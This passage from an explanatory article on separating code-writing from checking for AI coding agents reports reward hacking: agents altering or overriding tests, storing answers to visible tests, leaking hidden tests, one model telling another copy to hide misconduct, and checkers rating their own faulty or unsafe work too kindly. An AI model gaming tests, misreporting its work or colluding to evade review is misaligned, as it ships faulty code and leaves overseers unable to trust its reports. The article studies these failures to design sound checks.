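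For the 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They found no clear trend in reward hacking over time across all developers, but it declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. Newer models also solve more of the problems without cheating, so the decline might mean only that they now cheat on tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

### Figures for models released in 2026

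Developers and outside evaluators were already reporting this behaviour in 2025. Zhong and colleagues recount that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that o3 had interfered with the clock a scoring program used. OpenAI reported reward hacking in an early version of one of its reasoning models. Counts of the behaviour were still unsettled, and Anthropic (2025) had to correct the figures for impossible coding tasks in its Claude 4 system card, the safety report that accompanies a model's release.

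Anthropic has continued to report results on coding problems with no honest solution. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% of them by default and on 37.5% when its instructions discouraged cheating, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of a later card. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% and 20.0%, according to the same summary. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 45% by default and 12.5% with the added instructions, according to All Things How. Opus 4.7 therefore cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default, but the instructions reduced its cheating much more.

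Such instructions may not have the same effect on every kind of work. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 31.6% with the added instructions and 24.0% without them. A team that relies on such instructions should test them with its own model and tasks, and again when it changes models.

The testing company Gray Swan compared newer models across 25 scenarios and found wide differences in how often they exploited gaps in the evaluation. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. These scenarios concern reward hacking in general, so the figures are not rates of test tampering. They suggest that a low rate is achievable,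 but that a buyer can't assume a newer model has one.

Cheating can also distort estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. Keeping tests out of the agent's folder is evidently not enough if the agent's code runs alongside them.

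The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A manager who judges a coding agent by how many tests it passes uses the most lenient of these scoring rules, usually without knowing how many passes came from cheating.

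OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. This matters in any workflow where the maker can send messages to a checker running on the same model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

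### When changing a test is legitimate

A rule that nobody may ever change a test would keep many bad tests in place. If the invoicing company decides to round tax once per invoice instead of on every line, tests written for the old rule will fail on correct code, and somebody will have to change them. A test can also be wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues found one that failed correct programs because they didn't reproduce a spelling mistake in a message. In an audit that Rajan cites, OpenAI examined 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had already screened, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

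Gabor and colleagues object that ImpossibleBench's tests are wrong by design, so an agent that repairs one is arguably doing something useful. In one example, a test required two values to be different when they should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require the same value and added a comment explaining why. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the instructions prohibited changing the tests.

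That count is too harsh as a measure of dishonesty, because the agent was right about the test and left an explanation that a reviewer could read. But Zhong and colleagues chose the right thing to count for separation of duties, because the agent decided that the standard was wrong, replaced it, and passed its own work under the replacement. Another agent may do the same when it is mistaken about the test, and its work will still pass.

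A reviewer can ask whether a test change has a reason independent of the new code, such as a revised tax rule or a written description that contradicts the test. The new code's failure to pass the test doesn't count as one. The agent can still report a faulty test and propose a correction, but the old test stays in force until another party accepts the change.

### From benchmark rates to ordinary work

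The 54% rate applies to impossible tasks, where the tests conflict with the instructions, and not to all of an agent's work. If 1 in 50 ordinary tasks contained such a conflict and an agent forced a pass in half of those, it would cheat on 1% of tasks. A team whose agents produce 30 changes a day would then receive about three changes with forced passes every ten working days.

Rates measured on tasks that have honest solutions are of a similar size. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5 (2.3%). Rajan examined 1,344 passing solutions from five leading models on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. But another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two audits used different models, attempts and standards of proof, and Rajan describes the lower figure as a minimum.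 The gap is too large to treat either figure as the error rate of coding agents.

None of these studies counted tampering in a company's everyday pull requests, where the rate could be higher or lower than in the benchmarks. EvilGenie deliberately made cheating easy, which may raise its rates. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation it was in, so it might behave differently elsewhere. Every count also omits undetected cheating.

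The low rates also depend on the person directing the agent wanting correct code. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write wrong solutions that would still pass the tests, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It produced a passing solution that behaved differently from the reference on 57.8% of the tasks when given part of the correct fix, and on 32.0% without it. The difference appeared on a case covered by the task description in only 21.8% and 10.2% of tasks, respectively, so some of these solutions may have been valid alternatives. Even 10.2% is about ten times the share of wrong solutions that Rajan confirmed on DeepSWE, where nobody had asked for a fault. A passing test suite is therefore much weaker evidence that code is free of a fault an engineer wants to get past a colleague than that it is free of an agent's occasional shortcut.

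## Deciding who writes the tests

One agent may write both the code and its tests, as long as another party controls some of the tests that decide whether the company accepts the code. Preventing tampering is not enough, because an honest agent that misunderstands its task can write faulty code and then write tests that it passes.

### A late fee charged a day early

Suppose the invoicing company tells an agent to add a £25 late fee to any invoice "not paid by the due date". Under the company's contracts, customers who pay on the due date are on time. The agent reads "by" as "before", so its code charges everyone who pays on the due date or later. The agent then writes three tests for an invoice due on 30 June.

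| Payment date | Fee under the contract | Fee the code charges | Fee the test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 June | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 30 June | £0 | £25 | £25 |
| 1 July | £25 | £25 | £25 |

All three tests pass, and together they run every line of the new code. The tests for 29 June and 1 July would pass under either reading. Only the 30 June test could expose the fault, and the agent has written the wrong expected result into it. If 400 customers pay on the due date each month, the company overcharges them by £10,000 a month in total.

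Automating a check does not make it independent. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks checks of an agent's work in five levels, with automatic comparisons against a known answer at the top and a model's opinion near the bottom. Of 50 publicly shared agent workflows, 70% relied mainly on the top two levels. Macedo treats a separate checker as the standard precaution where a model judges the work. But the late-fee tests belong on the top level, and they are wrong because the agent chose the expected answers. A workflow that relies on automatic tests therefore also needs a second party.

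### One agent in a single session

The agent can write the code and then the tests in the same conversation. This arrangement uses the fewest resources, only a little computing and nobody else's time. The tests catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, such as a crash on an unpaid invoice. They also fail if a later programmer breaks the feature by accident.

They don't catch misreadings like the one above. They also miss faults in the code when the task's instructions are clear, because a model that can see faulty code tends to treat the code's behaviour as correct.

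Early research could barely measure this effect because many generated tests did not run. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) found that the models produced no valid test for 87% of defects on average. When valid tests missed a defect, it was usually because they didn't include the input needed to trigger it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models attempt programming tasks and kept some of the wrong solutions, leaving out those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests because their faults were too easy to find. They then put each remaining solution into a conversation as if the model had just written it, and asked the model for tests. A fault counted as caught if a test failed on the wrong solution and passed on a correct one.

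The tests caught about 14% of the faults. Tests the same models wrote in a fresh session containing only the task description caught 25%. The faults were chosen to be hard, so neither figure shows how many faults tests would catch in everyday work, but the difference appeared with all five models.

Showing a model both the description and the code was hardly better than showing it the code alone. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step or question its own tests did not close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it had to question them, but still caught fewer faults than when it saw only the description.

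Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found a similar effect with real bugs. They took the buggy and repaired versions of 318 methods (small units of a program) from open-source Java projects. Eleven models wrote tests from different starting material, and the researchers ran every test on both versions.

| What the model saw | Tests that passed only on the buggy version | Tests that passed only on the repaired version |
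|---|---|---|
| Repaired code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description without the code | 2.69% | 4.50% |

The middle column counts tests that pass only when the bug is present, and the last column counts tests that would catch the bug. Most of the other tests passed on both the buggy and the repaired code. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried to measure the problem by counting every test that passed on buggy code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found that over 90% of those tests also passed on the repaired code, so the earlier count included many harmless tests.

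A more capable model may not solve this. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also wrote the most bug-defending tests from buggy code. They seem good at working out what code does, which is a disadvantage when the code is wrong. But most of the models studied date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Tests first, then frozen

An agent can write the tests before it writes the code. Somebody then freezes the tests, so the agent can run them but needs another party's agreement to change them. Writing the tests first keeps the code from influencing the expected answers, and freezing them keeps the agent from weakening them on its own when its code fails.

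Freezing the tests matters because agents often revise code and tests together. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, built a workflow that does this with OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex. It produced correct code in 72% of runs. One reason they give for the failures is that revising both together can change a correct test to match buggy code.

Freezing the tests doesn't remove the agent's misreadings. In the late-fee example, the agent would write a test with a £25 fee for payment on 30 June, then write code to match. Correct code would fail the frozen test. Somebody who knows the contracts should read the tests before the freeze. This is usually quicker than reading the code, because a test puts the agent's interpretation in a single line, such as "paid on 30 June, charged £25".

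The other drawback is delay. Agents find problems with tests while coding, such as a test that calls a function by a name the program no longer uses, and each correction then waits for approval.

The results from Konstantinou and colleagues are encouraging for this arrangement but don't measure it directly, because their better-performing tests came from a separate session and were not frozen. An agent that writes tests and then code in one conversation might do worse, since its first interpretation stays in its context.

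### A second agent that sees only the specification

A second agent can write the tests from the specification while the first writes the code. The test writer needs to know how to call the program, including the name of the fee function and the date format, but it should not see the code.

How much this agent catches depends mostly on how much the specification contains. In their main experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi, who work at TD Bank, gave a model short task descriptions that left out some of the rules, as real requests often do. The resulting code included 30 buggy drafts. A separate model then wrote tests without seeing the code:

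- From the short description alone, its tests caught none of the 30 bugs, and doubling the number of tests caught only three.
- When told to try invalid inputs and unusual cases, it caught 18.
- Given the full rules in a paragraph, it caught 27.
- Given the rules as a list, with one test for each, it caught all 30.

When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the number of bugs detected fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were still accurate, but none covered the missing rules.

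The perfect score should be treated with some caution because Haeri and Ghelichi wrote most of the tasks themselves and chose ones with easily forgotten rules, so the list more or less named each bug. On four further tasks, tests written from the list caught 9 of 12 bugs. In one miss, the rule required a size of at least 1. The model tested 0, which the code already rejected, but not −1, which the code accepted. The 45 valid submissions for eight algorithmic tasks contained no bugs, so the experiment cannot show whether such tests would catch logic errors.

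Konstantinou and colleagues got a more encouraging result using deliberately vague versions of simple programming tasks. Tests written from those descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. The two findings are compatible because a model can often infer the meaning of a vague request, but not a contract term that nobody mentioned.

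For the late fee, a second agent that receives only the phrase "by the due date" may misread it too, especially if it runs on the same model. If it reads the phrase correctly, the first agent's code will fail its 30 June test. The disagreement shows that the specification is unclear, even before anyone knows which agent is right. If the specification instead says that payment on the due date is on time, the second agent has a good chance of catching the fault.

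The model calls are cheap. Haeri and Ghelichi spent about $6 to $7 per thousand small tasks on the whole process, with or without the rules, though changes to a large program would cost more. Most of the expense is the time somebody spends writing the rules. Having a model recover the rules from existing code is a weaker substitute for writing them by hand. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen inspected descriptions that two models had written from buggy code, and found that 15% of one model's descriptions and 21% of the other's preserved the bug.

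Tests written without clear rules can also reject good code. On three tasks with less obvious rules, tests written from the short description failed correct code in 33% of checks, while tests written from the full rules never did. Developers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

### Held-out tests

Agents need some tests they can run while they work, so the company hides only part of the test suite from them. The hidden tests catch code written to fit the visible tests and code whose parts work separately but fail together.

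*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on large programs. Its 30 tasks, released in May 2026, range from a small program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For each task, the researchers wrote a reference program that passes both sets. Their measure, the reward hacking gap, is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed.

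Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the held-out ones. The average gap for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which attempts to develop. More capable models had smaller gaps, so newer agents may do better, but every model in the study had some gap.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. SpecBench finds that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. However, length is a rough guide to difficulty and explains only about a fifth of the variation.

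In the most extreme example, OpenAI's Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The surrounding software kept the table because it compared attempts only by their scores on the visible tests.

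Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed in combination. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the part that grouped records could not use columns that another part had added. An honest programmer who ran out of time could leave the same fault, so "reward hacking" is a harsh name for it. The gap between the visible and held-out scores is better understood as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

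Human supervision probably narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. The team also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance. Its gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for agents working alone on the same task. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs. The test suite used to develop it had contained only valid programs, so the agent and its supervisor never saw a test fail because of this flaw.

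Showing the agents more of the difficult tests cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it on the compiler task by 25 points. A company therefore can't rely on more difficult visible tests to replace the hidden ones.

The hidden tests should come from someone who worked from the contracts, because hiding a test does not make its answer right. If the company hid a third of the late-fee agent's own tests from the agent that wrote the code, it could catch code that stores the expected answers, but the tests would still contain the misreading.

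Held-out tests also become less useful over time, because each time the company tells the agent which hidden test failed and why, that test is effectively no longer hidden. Reporting only that the code failed keeps the tests hidden for longer but makes the fault harder to fix. The company has to pay for a second set of tests and keep replacing the ones it has revealed.

### Acceptance tests owned by a person

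An acceptance test checks whether a program does what the people who requested it need. Its owner is a named person who decides the expected answer and approves any change to it. For the late fee, the company's finance manager might write, "An invoice due on 30 June and paid on 30 June has no late fee."

The finance manager can catch the misreading with that sentence because they know the contract and haven't seen the code. They don't need to program, because an agent can turn the sentence into a working test, as long as somebody checks that the test uses the same dates and amount.

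Acceptance tests miss whatever their owner did not think of. The finance manager may forget about customers in other time zones, whose payments leave on 30 June but arrive in London on 1 July. Long-established test suites have the same limitation. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced human-written changes in open-source projects with model-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-4o's versions passed for 124 changes, the most of any model tested, but manual inspection of 212 changes showed that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

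This arrangement uses the finance manager's time, which is the most expensive. If each example takes three minutes and a rule needs ten examples, every new rule takes half an hour. None of these studies compares acceptance tests owned by a person with the other arrangements. The argument for them is that catching a misreading requires access to the right answer, and for a contract term, it is often a person who has that access.

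### Breaking the code to check the tests

Whoever writes the tests, the company needs a way to check whether they would detect a fault. Coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, is a common measure but a poor guide here. In the single-session arrangement that Konstantinou and colleagues studied, the tests averaged over 95% coverage with every model, yet caught about 14% of the faults. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage rose with bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but was not a reliable guide to bug detection when they wrote tests from buggy code.

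Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a fault if at least one of them fails, and the mutation score is the share of faults they detect.

A correct version of the late-fee code charges £25 for payments after 30 June. A first suite contains two correct tests, for payments on 20 June and 10 July. A second suite adds a test for a payment on 30 June, which should incur no fee.

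| Fault placed in the code | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Also charges payments on the due date | Missed | Noticed |
| Charges only payments before the due date | Noticed | Noticed |
| Charges only payments on the due date | Noticed | Noticed |
| Charges £26 for late payment | Noticed | Noticed |
| Charges £1 for payment on time | Noticed | Noticed |
| Mutation score | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

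Both suites run every line, so each has 100% coverage. Only the mutation score shows that the first suite has no test for the due date itself.

Mutation testing can expose weak tests, but even a perfect score doesn't mean that the code is right, because the tool measures the tests against the current code. The agent that misread "by" wrote tests for 29 June, 30 June and 1 July, and its code charges a fee on the last two dates. If the tool alters that code so that it no longer charges on the due date, 30 June, the altered copy is the program the company wanted. The agent's 30 June test fails on that copy, and the tool counts the failure as a detected fault. The other four kinds of fault also make a test fail, so the agent's wrong tests score 100%.

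It also uses a lot of computing time. A program with 2,000 possible faults and a two-minute test suite would need about 67 hours on one machine. Teams can reduce this by altering only the lines in the current change and running only the tests that execute those lines. Some alterations don't change what the program does, so no test could detect them and someone has to exclude them. The coding agent should not decide which ones to exclude, since it could dismiss every fault that its tests missed.

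### Human programmers test their own code

Programmers routinely write tests for their own work, and few people consider this a breach of separation of duties. A stricter rule for agents might seem unfair, especially since agents can write good tests. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while human-written tests detected 17.2%.

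That comparison gives the models an advantage. They received relevant material from each project and wrote their tests for the moment when a bug is fixed, whereas the human tests were general-purpose. Bugs that last long enough to need a recorded fix have often got past the existing tests. The study still suggests that a model's tests are worth having, and that human-written tests are not guaranteed to catch bugs either.

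The objection is right that programmers may test their own code, but a careful team also has a colleague review the change, and a tester or customer may try it before release. The programmer has probably talked to the finance department and may know how it treats the due date. An agent can go from a one-line request to finished code in minutes without any of this.

Agents can also repeat a mistake more widely. Ten programmers might interpret "by the due date" differently, and one would probably ask what it meant, but ten copies of the same model are more likely to interpret it the same way. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the errors in model-written tests clustered tightly, while human errors were widely spread.

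### What the coding agent may write, propose and touch

The agent that writes the code may also write new tests for it, including tests of internal details that nobody else would think to check. The company can accept a change on those tests alone if anyone could reverse it within minutes and it affects neither money nor access to data. Before accepting any other change, the company must have a second party supply or examine tests of the new behaviour, taking the expected answers from the specification, a contract or the person who requested the change. The second party can be another agent if neither the coding agent nor whoever directs it can control that agent, and if the specification states the rules that matter. If the meaning of a rule is in doubt, a person with authority over the rule decides what it means.

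The agent may propose changes to existing tests, frozen tests and acceptance tests, but it may not make them. When an instruction is unclear, it may likewise only propose a reading. In the late-fee case, it should report that "by the due date" has two meanings and show the fee under each one for the 30 June example. The finance manager then picks the correct fee, and that choice becomes an acceptance test.

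The agent may not read or change held-out tests. It also may not change the program that runs the official tests, the settings that determine which tests count, the list of faults used in mutation testing, or the recorded results. A change to what customers pay must wait until someone is available to supply or examine its tests.

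## Choosing a checker that does not share the maker's errors

A checker that nobody on the maker's side controls can still miss the maker's mistakes, because two parties that rely on the same false assumption will pass the same faulty work. To catch a mistake, the checker has to differ from the maker in a way that is relevant to that mistake.

### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020 Citibank, which was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It instead wired them about $894 million of its own money, which covered all the outstanding principal, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2022).

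One person entered the payment in the bank's Flexcube software, another checked it, and a senior manager approved it. Flexcube treated the transaction as a full repayment of the loan, so staff had to direct the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank. According to the district court's opinion of February 2021, all three believed that entering the internal account in the "principal" field would do this. They also had to enter it in the "front" and "fund" fields, as Flexcube's manual explained. The manager looked at the entry and wrongly confirmed that the principal was going to the internal account.

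Maker-checker requires two people. Citibank used three, and none of them had a motive to send the money to the wrong place. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who compared the entry with the manual could have caught the mistake. A simple program could also have caught it by comparing the $894 million about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million the bank meant to pay, and it would not have needed any information about the three fields.

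Citibank found the error the next day and recovered about $385 million. The district court ruled that the remaining lenders could keep about $500 million, but that ruling did not stand, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its changes to the invoicing program. If a checker catches 90% of mistakes whatever their cause, 0.5% of changes go out with a mistake. Now suppose the checker misses 40% of the agent's mistakes because it misreads the same contract terms, and catches 90% of the rest. The shared misreadings leave mistakes in 2.0% of changes and other misses add 0.3%, so 2.3% of changes go out with a mistake.

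The company might respond by adding a second checker identical to the first. With n such checkers, the share of changes that go out faulty is:

$$r = e\left[\,b + (1-b)\,m^{n}\right]$$

Here e is the share of changes with a mistake (5%), b is the share of mistakes in the blind spot (40%), and m is the share of other mistakes that each checker misses (10%).

| Checks on each change | Changes that go out faulty | Faulty changes per 1,000 |
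|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50 |
| One checker with no blind spot | 0.5% | 5 |
| One checker with the blind spot | 2.3% | 23 |
| Two identical checkers with the blind spot | 2.03% | About 20 |
| One checker with the blind spot, plus a crude check of another kind | 1.15% | About 12 |

The crude check in the last row catches only half of the mistakes that reach it, but those include mistakes in the blind spot. It therefore helps more than a second checker that catches 90% of the mistakes it can see. The rate stays above 2.0% no matter how many identical checkers the company adds.

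The formula overestimates the second checker, because it assumes that the checker has an independent chance of catching every mistake outside the blind spot. A manager who wrongly treated two such checkers as independent would expect only 0.05% of changes to go out faulty, about a fortieth of the real rate. The 40% is invented, so a company has to estimate its own figure, for instance with seeded faults, which are known errors placed in the work on purpose.

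A designer can try to reduce the errors that the maker and checker share by giving the checker its own conversation, separate instructions, separate evidence or a different model, or by using a check that involves no model. Some of these options help much more than others.

### Reviewing in the same conversation

Many teams have an agent write a change and then ask it, in the same conversation, whether the change is good. This is easy to build and takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts the answer. The bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

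Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were each tested on rating work in one of three positions: in a new conversation where the user supplied it, in a follow-up question after the model had apparently produced it, or in the same response that produced it.

For the main coding test, the models wrote patches (sets of edits) for SWE-bench tasks and rated their correctness on a ten-point scale. The projects' own tests determined which patches were correct. Khullar and colleagues summarise the ratings using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

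| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same response that produced the patch | 0.89 |

Ratings given in a new conversation ranked a faulty patch above a correct one in about 1 of 100 pairs. This rose to about 11 in 100 when the ratings were given in the same response that produced the patch. The bias raised the ratings of faulty patches, the ones a checker most needs to catch, more than those of correct patches.

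In a second coding test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that appeared to come from the project's maintainers and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked the model to rate each patch's security risk or decide whether to approve it. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

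The computer-use tests covered tasks such as sorting email and responding to system notifications. One set contained 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In another set, an assistant facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite pattern, with a high rating for its own action and a low one in a new conversation, was five to ten times less common.

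Telling the model who wrote the work made little difference. In a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author. A team therefore can't fix the bias by adding "another model wrote this" to a follow-up question in the same conversation. A larger reasoning budget didn't consistently reduce the bias either.

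The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by another model, AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as its own. Many teams evaluate a checker on a fixed set of examples, usually from people or other models. A checker that scores 0.89 on the work it will review would score 0.99 on such a test. A fair test has to use work that the checking model has just produced, in the same conversation format as the real workflow.

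These experiments used short tasks, often with a single action, and the bias did not appear for every model in every setting. It may be larger or smaller in an agent's day-long session. But the remedy, copying the patch and the task into a new conversation and asking for the check there, takes only some extra computing. Konstantinou and colleagues similarly found that models write better tests in a fresh session than after seeing their own faulty code.

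A checker that achieves an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation may still miss errors in other work. In the ImpossibleBench study, models reading the records of other agents' work missed at least a third of the cheating on SWE-bench. A new conversation removes one source of error, but the same model will probably still misread the same contract term.

### Rewording the instructions

There is only weak evidence that giving the checker a different character, for instance by telling it to be sceptical, stops it from sharing the maker's errors. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. They prompted the models with a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Programs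 from different prompts failed on the same tests almost as often as programs from the same prompt.

Those prompts told models how to write code, but instructions for reviewing code might matter more. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a model's tests caught far more bugs when the prompt named things to check, such as invalid inputs. A reviewing agent for the invoicing program would probably be helped more by "test a payment made on the due date" than by "be a demanding reviewer".

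Someone other than whoever directs the maker should also control these instructions. Otherwise, under the rule for counting parties, the maker and the checker are one party.

### Independent programs that fail together

N-version programming, which is much older than language models, relies on the idea that separate authors make separate mistakes. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given versions both fail on 1 input in a million.

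Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the universities of Virginia and California at Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a threat. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran them all on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

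The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

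Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

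Changing the coding tool or the language didn't reliably prevent shared errors. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 81 of 146 pairs written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of 158 pairs from different coding tools.

Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. A reviewing agent that made the same mistake would find nothing wrong with the code.

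Voting still reduced the average number of failures in the million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that decided by majority. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. But one bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and almost any two partners would outvote it. Voting removed the unusual faults but not the common one, so the 95th percentile barely moved, from 429 failures to 419.

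Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit in their contest programs, across a wider range of problems. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. Contract terms such as a due date tend to produce edge cases.

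These experiments measure programs that fail together, whereas a reviewing agent reads a program that already exists. Reading might be easier than writing, or the finished code might lead the reviewer to make the same assumption as the maker. The studies don't show which effect is larger, but they give little reason to expect independent errors.

### Using another company's model

A different model is still a better checker than the same one, but how much better depends on the pair. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another.

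When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had more options, the models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

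A different name doesn't guarantee a different model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Part of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. The figures also don't measure how often both models are wrong, which falls as models improve. A company that switches to two better models may have fewer faults overall but a checker that misses a larger share of them.

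Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key, as happens when a model grades other models' work. The grading model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In some cases the overstatement was especially large for models from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. A cheap, weak checker can therefore approve mistakes it shares with the maker and also send back good work.

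The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models make more similar errors. In the contest programs, the stronger models' failures differed more from those of other models. On a scale where zero means independence, the least similar pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80, while a pair of weaker models scored 2.40. The tasks may explain the conflict, because there are fewer ways to get a multiple-choice question wrong than a program. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both studies. Neither price nor brand is a reliable guide, so a company should choose its maker and checker by testing candidates on its own past mistakes.

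### Shortcuts that pass from agent to agent

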